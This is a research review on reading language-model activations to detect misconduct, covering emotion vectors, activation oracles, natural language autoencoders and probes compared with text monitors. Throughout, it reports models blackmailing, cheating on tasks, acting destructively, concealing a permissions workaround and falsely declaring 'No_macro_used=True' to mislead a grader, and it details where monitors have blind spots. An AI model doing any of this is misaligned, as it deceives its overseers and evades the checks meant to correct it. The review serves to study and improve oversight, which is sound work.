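Some of Peiris's other arguments are weaker. Peiris thinks the rise in "satisfied" when the proof was wrong doesn't fit the functional-emotion hypothesis, but people also feel satisfied when they mistakenly think they have finished something. Peiris also expects real desperation to look desperate, but people can do desperate things while appearing calm. At one point Peiris writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the text but not the behaviour, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly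 the reverse.

Adding the desperate vector increased both blackmail and cheating, so the vector has a causal effect on behaviour, but the steering results can't show what it represents. If it partly represents having no way out, adding it would also shift the model's representation of its situation, and the two hypotheses would predict the same behaviour.

### The missing comparison

Anthropic could have separated the hypotheses better by using emotion vectors and SAE features on the same episodes. Peiris lists which methods the system card reports for each kind of episode:

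| Episodes in Mythos Preview | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Steering with features for forbidden acts | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Concealing a permissions workaround | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Concealing access to a leaked answer | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
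| Failed tasks leading to reward hacking | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The system card gives no emotion results for the two cover-ups, its most worrying episodes. Peiris's main proposal is to run the emotion vectors on both. The permissions case is especially useful because the verbalizer described "escalating excitement" while the model built its exploit but used purely strategic language for the clean-up. Peiris predicts that emotion activity will continue through both stages if the functional-emotion hypothesis is right, but will go flat or neutral once the concealment begins if the situational-context hypothesis is right.

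A second proposal, from Peiris, needs no new transcripts. It would compare emotion vectors with features such as "avoiding suspicion", repeating the comparison that gave a cosine similarity of about 0.13 for the "unsafe and risky code" feature.

A cosine of 0.13 means that one emotion vector accounts for only about 1.7% of a concealment feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017), but many vectors together could account for much more. If all 171 emotion vectors were perpendicular to one another, a feature made up of equal parts of each would have a cosine of only 1/√171 ≈ 0.08 with any of them, even though it lay entirely within the space they span. Real emotion vectors overlap, so the numbers would differ, but a feature could still have a low cosine with each vector when the vectors together account for much of it. A better calculation would measure how much of each concealment feature lies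 in the space spanned by all the emotion vectors together.

Third, Peiris proposes applying SAE features to the failed tasks to see whether features for reward hacking activate before, alongside or after desperation. If they activate first or at the same time, Peiris would count desperation as a correlate of the situation rather than the cause of the cheating. That doesn't follow, because desperation could still make the model more likely to act on an idea it already represents. The order is still worth knowing, since a feature that activates earlier gives a better early warning.

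If the emotion vectors stay flat during the cover-ups while the concealment features are active, developers can't use a calm reading as evidence that a model is behaving well. Emotion vectors might still catch failures caused by pressure, but developers would need probes or features that target deliberate concealment to monitor for it. Steering a model towards calm might also change how it sounds without reducing the concealment.

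If the emotion vectors closely track the concealment features, one general set of vectors could help detect several kinds of misconduct. Researchers would still have to work out which emotions signal danger in which setting, and compare the cover-ups with honest work of similar difficulty. Two episodes from early versions of one model can't establish that a monitor is reliable, though they can reveal a blind spot.

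### Evidence since April

No one, including Anthropic, seems to have published the comparison as of early December 2026. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a September 2026 paper on AI consciousness, cites Peiris's test as built around this ambiguity. Anthropic reported in its June system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes acts destructively, and that its activations indicate awareness that the actions are transgressive. This makes representations of rule-breaking look promising for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether emotion vectors would detect such actions.

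The closest experiment is small. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* describes tests on Gemma-2-2B in which the model has failed a coding task seven times, faces shutdown after an eighth failure, and can fake a pass. The author built an "authorization" direction from stories about agents acting with or without permission, and made it perpendicular to the calm vector. In one scenario, steering with this direction could lower the cheating rate from 65% to 20% or raise it to 72%. A feature of the situation could therefore change behaviour independently of calm, as Peiris's hypothesis predicts.

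The same experiments raise doubts about calm as a safety signal. Steering towards calm and confidence together increased cheating from 26% to 44% in one scenario, but reduced it from 46% to 8% in another. But these results deserve little weight because the direction was perpendicular only to calm and could have overlapped with other emotions, the model was very small, and two AI judges agreed only moderately about what counted as cheating. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against writing produced with language models.

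### The case for keeping the emotional reading

The best reply to Peiris is that a vector can track both a situation and an emotion. Appraisal psychologists hold that emotions depend on how someone evaluates a situation, including whether it matters to them and whether they can control it. A vector whose activation rises when every option has failed and falls when a new one appears therefore behaves as functional desperation should. The Tylenol tests also fit this account, because the fear vector's activation increased with the danger rather than with any emotional wording.

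Supporters also don't need one emotion to explain every kind of misconduct. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* notes that the same desperate pattern led to reward hacking in one setting and blackmail in another. Haste could lead to destruction, and desperation to cheating. Peiris objects that a theory this flexible is hard to disprove. That is fair, but explanations based on the model's situation are also hard to disprove, because one could describe almost any change in its activations as a change of situation.

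The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors partly resemble appraisal but doubt that they are functional emotions. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and its pattern in the brain varies from one occasion to the next. To them, a fear vector that is always the same seems more like a learned representation of what the word "fear" means. That consistency is an advantage for detection, because a monitor needs a direction that keeps its meaning. The Mythos Preview results complicate Goldenberg and Gross's claim that the vectors don't reorganise processing, since steering with the vectors changed how often the model stopped to deliberate.

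*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts a limited but genuine form of functional emotion, because the representations have internal structure and affect behaviour. It concedes that they meet only some of the published conditions for counting as representations. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a forum post, warns that human labels may still mislead, because a vector called "desperate" could be helping the model to manage conflicting constraints. An operator who took the label literally might look for distress and overlook a model that was running out of permitted options without being distressed.

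During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and repair badly framed tasks. This use works whether a vector represents desperation or having no way forward, because either could mean the task is broken, and a person can check the task directly.

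## The view that activations should be translated into sentences

Some researchers prefer activation verbalizers, which describe activations in sentences, because a sentence can be more precise than a single word or a list of features. The dispute over the "desperate" vector arose because one word had to stand for whatever the direction represents. A sentence such as "The user wants an odd number, but even numbers earn a reward" also states how its concepts are related. A list of active features for "odd", "even" and "reward" would be the same if odd numbers earned the reward.

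Sentences are also convenient for finding mismatches. A reviewer can compare the description of an activation with the chain of thought from the same moment and look for a motive that appears only in the description, without choosing the motive in advance. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language long before the model switched to it. In one case "Russian" appeared before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

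Researchers can train a verbalizer in two main ways. They can teach it to answer questions whose answers they already know, or they can reward it for descriptions that let a second model rebuild the activation.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took the first approach. An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations from another model along with a question about them, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The question contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

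new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The correct answer was always known from the text, so the oracle could learn by ordinary supervised training. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

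The researchers then tested whether oracles could find information that was not in the text. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training, so they had learned something fairly general. But they matched or beat the best methods that didn't use activations on only two of the three kinds of secret. The strongest of those methods was to start a sentence with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

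Oracles often give wrong answers, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether a model suspects it is being tested, an oracle may answer yes only because that is a plausible reply to the question.

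*Decoding Hidden Deception in Reasoning LLMs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents StateWitness, which tries to detect deception by reading a model's hidden states and answering questions about them. To produce a score, StateWitness compares how strongly it favours each of two permitted replies. This score gives a reviewer no more detail than a probe does.

### Training through a sentence and back

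A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature scores. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- **The verbalizer** receives one activation, usually from about two thirds of the way up the model, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
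- **The reconstructor** reads only the explanation and produces an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the activation, z the explanation and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. Suppose a toy activation is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the estimate is (0.8, 0, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. To judge whether that is good, they compare it with the error from ignoring the explanation and always guessing the average activation h̄:

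variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.32, and using the explanations typically gives an error of 0.08, the variance explained is 0.75. A score of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction, and 0 would mean that the explanations didn't help.

Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them preliminary training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next, which in practice produced summaries of the text. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this training alone, the reconstructions explained about 0.3–0.4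 of the variance in the activations.

Reinforcement learning then improved on the summaries. For one activation, the verbalizer might write three explanations that lead to reconstruction errors of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.32. Training makes the explanation with the smallest error more likely and the one with the largest error less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations to predict the activations better. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm start. By the end of training, the autoencoders explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance in the activations.

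This process doesn't reward readable English, so the two parts could develop a private code. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations became garbled while reconstruction improved. To check for a code in the final versions, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

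### The rigged calculator

In one safety test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to its own answer. That is a simpler cause than lying about what the tool returned, though the behavior might look like lying. The explanations did refer to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.

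They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the original problem, and the early answer influenced the final one more than the tool's result did. This is good evidence that the model calculated the answer in advance. The evidence that it had no plan to deceive is weaker because it depends on what the verbalizer left out. Still, a reviewer with only a deception score for the whole transcript could not have distinguished these explanations.

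### The script that declared no macros

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain why. The verbalizer's output described reasoning about a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead the grader.

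A text monitor could have caught the false declaration by comparing it with the script, so the violation itself was not hidden. The explanation adds a motive, which distinguishes an attempt to fool a grader from a careless mistake. But Anthropic had no direct way to confirm that motive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore studied reasoning about rewards in a simpler setting. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

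Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

Adding this direction to the activation at a single token made the model answer with odd numbers much more often than adding a random direction did. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse", changed the rhyme the model used to finish a couplet, but only about half the time.

These experiments show that the explanations contain ideas that affect behaviour, but not that every sentence in them is true, since the reconstructor can turn even a false sentence into a direction. The odd-number result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public service.

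### Testing for unspoken suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most systematic test was of evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and expressed no suspicion, but the verbalizer's output included the phrase "feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each one. A language model graded the explanations, and a transcript was flagged if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

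The grader flagged only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Each transcript had 50 explanations, so even rare grading errors could have produced many false flags.

Nobody can observe what the model really believes about being tested, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the flag rate moved with it:

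- **Tests instead of real use.** The flag rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction for being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
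- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering result is the least informative of these. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so they changed its input directly. The result shows that the verbalizer can recognise a representation of being tested, but not that it reliably reports one that arises naturally. The other two comparisons are closer to real use, but they also change the text. An explanation such as "consistent with swebench task format" might mean that the model suspects a test or only that it recognises a familiar kind of problem.

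On the blackmail test, the verbalizer also detected the model's suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing. The random sample often skipped the relevant passage, and even explanations of tokens next to a written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

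### Finding a hidden motive

The same researchers also tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden goal. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It had learned from a fictional Oxford study that the models that score AI answers during training prefer answers with these habits. It had also learned to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found this common cause of the habits.

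Agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without access to the data that had created the goal, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. If runs were independent, an agent with a 13% chance of winning would win at least once in ten attempts about 75% of the time. An auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the incorrect ones.

It isn't clear where the NLA got its information. The researchers made the verbalizer from a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights already contained the fictional study. The verbalizer might have decoded the goal from the activation, or the activation might have triggered knowledge stored in those weights. Either would be useful for auditing a single model, but only decoding would show what the model represented at a particular moment. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on activations from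 two thirds of the way up this model revealed some of its odd habits but not their common cause.

### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations from Opus 4.6 with the original texts and found that statements about general themes were right much more often than those about details. Zhang and Turner's *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the figures as 64% for themes, 28% for named people or things and 24% for other details.

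Smaller models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Another NLA explanation was for a text that gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly indicated that the subject was someone's real name, but then gave three different wrong names.

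These percentages may overstate how often an explanation is wrong about the model. An activation can represent a guess about what comes next or an association that isn't in the text, and a judge comparing the explanation with the text would call an accurate description of either one unsupported. The explanations also carry enough information that another language model, given only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

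Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest giving more weight to themes and to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because they found these were more often true. They also tested whether the reconstructor could help detect false claims in the verbalizer's explanations. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

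All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can look up, but there is no such reference for statements about what a model intends or suspects. This affects every case where Anthropic used a verbalizer to interpret intent, including its conclusion that Mythos Preview saw its workaround for the blocked permission as legitimate. Blank and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark Denamganaï cites, take the strict position that if most of the claims people can check are false, they should have little confidence in the ones they can't. Anthropic takes a more moderate position, treating the explanations as a source of hypotheses and trying to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

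### Why accurate reconstruction can come with false sentences

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal itself is flawed, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. Suppose a verbalizer AV swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor AR swaps them back before reading. If σ stands for the swap and σ⁻¹ for its reversal, the complete process is

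AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction is identical, but a person reading the explanations would mistake every honest act for a deceptive one. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule this out. The proof shows that such a complete reversal is possible, not that training usually produces one, and the warm start makes it unlikely.

In a less extreme example, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements about the texts, then trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as usual. A judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, yet it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with normal summaries. For the normal NLA, the share of claims rated plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

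They suggest that a small amount of true content accounts for most of the reconstruction quality. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67. Training removes material that is useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary demanding the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. But a false statement that varies with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn what it correlates with.

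Researchers disagree about whether NLAs invent more as training continues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models, judges and training data, so Claude's NLAs may have avoided a problem that affects smaller ones.

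### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï also tested whether someone reading an explanation could reject a false account of the same activation, which is the ability that matters most to a monitor. The test used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. For each, a language model wrote a true description and up to eight false ones that changed one or two facts. Another language model then read the NLA's explanation and chose the description that matched it.

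The reader could usually tell which conversation an explanation came from, ranking the right description above those of other conversations 86% of the time. It ranked the right description above the altered ones only 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% when given an explanation from the wrong conversation. A reader with the transcript scored 99.9%. Explanations of Gemma-3-12B led to somewhat better scores, but still far below the score with the transcript.

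A transcript will always be the better source when it contains the answer, so Denamganaï added a test where it does not. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and some prompts included a hint. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to establish whether the hint had changed the answer. The test is like the hint experiments of 2025, but it examines the activations instead of the chain of thought.

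On one set of questions, a linear probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, so the activations contained some information about the hint's effect. None of the NLA's 465 explanations for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic. This is the most worrying of the outside results for detecting mismatches, because a reviewer comparing a clean answer with a clean explanation would have found no difference.

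However, the test covered two small models and a single token position, and explanations from other positions might have mentioned the hint. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle on Gemma. The oracle did no better, but it was only asked to "Describe this text." Asking it directly about the hint would have been a fairer test.

### Attempts to make the explanations more reliable

Dan Mossing, one of the original NLA researchers, has since worked on several of these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B. In one, the model had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations instead of the text itself. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal information a model has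 but doesn't report. It may matter less for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also let the verbalizer read activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, they used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little loss elsewhere. When they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge could only check claims about the text, so the reward may make explanations more believable without making them more truthful about motives.

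Scores on every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but some later got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. None of the changes had much effect on Bazzani and Mossing's own test of whether a hint had misled the model. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results count against that explanation, at least for other models and hints. Even on questions where knowing the right answer could not help, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen, though with a wide margin of error (0.67 to 0.96).

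Lek and colleagues changed the training goal because the usual reward, which depends on a single best guess of the activation, can fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the best single guess does not improve. Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. "Horizontal" then helps because it excludes candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it still does not reward truth directly.

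In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) argues for judging each claim separately against the activation, since an explanation can score well overall even when some of its claims are false. Another option is to remove what the text contributes to the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this by subtracting a model's original activations from those of a version trained to keep a secret word, then had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA recovered the word for most of the models. This method suits audits of new training, where developers can compare the model with its version from before the change.

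The amount of compute required limits all of these methods. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and agents' transcripts are often much longer. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. This helped to detect invented facts, which affected every token in a passage, but made secret words harder to find because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply. Averaging could also hide a brief thought about avoiding detection.

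## Whether comparing text with activations catches more than either alone

Using written reasoning and activations together takes more work than using one of them, so it's worth doing only if it catches misconduct that the better single method would miss. A fair test compares the combination with that method at the same false positive rate. Investigating every transcript that either method flags will catch more deception but also produce more false alarms, and lowering the cutoff on one method would do the same.

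Researchers have compared a model's text with its activations by scoring each separately and flagging disagreements, by turning both into graphs and measuring the distance between them, or by changing the model's input and checking whether the text and the activations change along with the answer.

### Flagging disagreement between two scores

The simplest design is to run a text monitor and a probe side by side, each with its own cutoff, and look for transcripts that the monitor passes but the probe flags.

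Most flags will be false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 94% of lies at a false positive rate of 3%, as one FIBS probe did on the two models that denied the same hidden goal. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 94 of them. It also flags 2,997 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 3% of its flags are correct.

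Requiring clean text removes very few of these false alarms, because most honest transcripts also have clean text. For example, suppose a text monitor catches half of the deceptive transcripts, flags 2% of the honest ones, and makes its errors independently of the probe.

| What the operator investigates | Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
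|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 94 | 2,997 | 3.0% |
| Text monitor flags | 50 | 1,998 | 2.4% |
| Mismatches (probe flags, text clean) | 47 | 2,937 | 1.6% |
| Flags from both | 47 | 60 | 44% |
| Flags from either | 97 | 4,935 | 1.9% |

A mismatch is less likely to be deceptive than an ordinary probe flag. The odds are

(1 / 999) × (0.94 / 0.03) × (0.5 / 0.98) ≈ 0.016

These factors are the odds that any transcript is deceptive, the evidence from the probe, and the evidence from the clean text. In the clean-text factor, 0.5 is the share of deceptive transcripts that look clean and 0.98 is the share of honest ones that do. Even if every deceptive transcript looked clean, that factor would be 1/0.98, so requiring clean text could raise the odds of deception by only about 2%. If the text monitor works better than chance, clean text is evidence of honesty. A mismatch can still be worth investigating,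 since nobody would have caught those 47 deceptive transcripts by reading them, but it isn't stronger evidence of deception than the probe's score alone.

Flags from both methods are far more reliable, but an operator who relied on them would catch slightly fewer cases than with the text monitor alone, and would miss every case with clean text. The 44% also depends on the two methods being independent. If the probe also flags half of the honest transcripts that the monitor flags, perhaps because both respond to crime fiction, then both methods flag 999 honest transcripts, and only 4.5% of all the transcripts they both flag are correctly flagged.

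Operators would therefore need another test for mismatches. A second detector as good as the probe, with errors unrelated to the probe's, would keep 44 of the 47 deceptive mismatches and 88 of the 2,937 honest ones, so a third of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same probe again wouldn't achieve this, because it would repeat most of its mistakes.

### Measuring the distance between two traces

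Instead of scoring each signal for signs of misconduct, researchers can ask whether the written steps correspond to the computation behind them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, introduced a method for this called CIE-Scorer and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. It has five steps:

1. Split the chain of thought into sentences. In each sentence, pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where substituting a different token would change most of what follows.
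2. Trace which internal features contributed to the model's prediction at those tokens. The result is a circuit, a graph of features and their influence on one another.
3. Use a small neural network to compress each sentence's circuit into a vector. The sequence of these vectors is the internal trace.
4. For the external trace, average the model's activations over the tokens of each sentence at layer 15, and use another small network to convert the averages to the same format.
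5. In each trace, link every sentence to the next one and to later sentences with similar vectors, then calculate the distance between the two resulting graphs.

The distance, called Fused Gromov–Wasserstein, depends on the best way of matching the sentences in one graph to those in the other. If the best match pairs each sentence with itself, the formula reduces to

distance = α × (average squared difference between links) + (1 − α) × (average squared difference between sentence vectors)

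With α at 0.5, an average difference of 0.1 for the links and 0.5 for the vectors gives a distance of 0.3.

Shen and colleagues trained the two small networks on FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which people labelled individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. The training loss for a faithful chain is its distance. For an unfaithful chain, the loss is how far the distance falls short of a chosen margin. If the margin is 1, a chain with a distance of 0.3 has a loss of 0.3 if it is faithful and 0.7 if it is unfaithful.

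On the benchmark's four sets of questions, CIE-Scorer classified 69–78% of chains correctly, compared with 53–74% for a language model that graded the text against a rubric. Reasoning that justified an answer the model had already chosen showed up mostly in the sentence-vector part of the distance, while steps that did not really support the answer showed up mostly in the link part.

These results don't establish that the comparison itself helps. Both traces come from the model's activations, so the "external" one isn't the text as a reader would understand it. If a model writes an innocent sentence for a hidden reason, that reason could affect both traces and leave the distance small. The networks also learn from the labels, so they could turn any pattern in the activations that predicts unfaithfulness into a distance. Shen and colleagues found that removing components generally lowered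 performance, but they did not try a classifier that used only the internal trace, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from comparing the traces and how much from training on labelled activations.

The method also transfers better between some types of questions than others. When trained on factual questions and tested on logic questions, it kept about 90% of its usual F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It kept less than half in most transfers to or from algebra problems.

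### Changing the input

Researchers can also compare text and activations without labels for faithfulness or deception. They change something in the prompt and run the model again. If the answer changes but the written reasoning does not, the reasoning probably left out something that affected the answer.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared text with activations in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict world events from news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and measured the change in the model's stated probability, averaged over three runs, and in a probe's score. They had trained the probe to predict whether a forecast would be correct, not to detect deception.

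Measuring the change in the text was harder because the model words its reasoning differently every time. The researchers compared the three original chains of thought with one another, then with the chains written after the article was removed. For example, if the originals have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another and 0.52 to the new ones, the change is 0.08. A result of zero or less means the text changed no more than it would have by chance.

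Across 1,303 removals, the change in the written reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with the change in the forecast. (Rank correlation measures whether larger changes in one go with larger changes in the other, and 1 is perfect.) The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than expected by chance. The probe's score moved in those 107 cases, and in 78.5% of them it moved in the same direction as the forecast.

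The model disclosed its use of evidence much more often when the researchers had added that evidence. When they inserted a fabricated article into each of 489 prompts, the model accepted the false evidence and cited it for 81.2% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the change in the probe's output had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the forecast, and it was in the right direction in 83.6% of cases.

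The gap between 0.565 and 0.215 overstates the probe's advantage. Only the probe's figure includes the insertions, and inserting fabricated articles may well have moved forecasts further than removing real ones, which would make the probe's correlation higher. The text measure also counts shared words and character sequences, not meaning. If the model rewrote "this makes a deal likely" as "this makes a deal unlikely", the measure would register almost no change, but a competent text monitor would notice. A probe for correctness probably tracks something close to confidence, which the stated probability also expresses.

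The 107 cases are better evidence, but the probe's output changed less in them (0.065) than in cases where the text changed and the forecast moved by a similar amount (0.088). Some of the forecast changes could also be due to chance, since each average comes from only three runs. Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, whose commercial product Silico ran the experiments under their supervision.

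A model that omits an article from its written reasoning isn't necessarily hiding it. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer immediately, without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of the test questions. The model also stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning. If a forecast is mostly settled before the model starts to write, the text may leave out an influential article because the article had already influenced the forecast by then.

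For monitoring, this method makes more sense as a follow-up than as a first screen. It requires several extra runs for every change, and an investigator has to guess what to change. That is practical for a few thousand flagged transcripts but not for all of a company's traffic. For example, an investigator who suspects that an agent is responding to a threat of replacement could remove the threat and see whether the action, the reasoning and the probe score all change.

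### Probes that beat text monitors

Comparing text with activations can help only if the activations contain evidence that a text monitor misses. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such evidence by running a version of the 2025 hint experiments on three small open models. They kept only chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. When a model chose the hinted option, the detector had to predict whether the model would have chosen it without the hint.

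The text monitor, GPT-5-nano, received the question, the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor on all three models, by a wide margin on Qwen and Gemma and a narrow one on Llama. Another probe did about as well as the monitor using only activations from before the model wrote any text.

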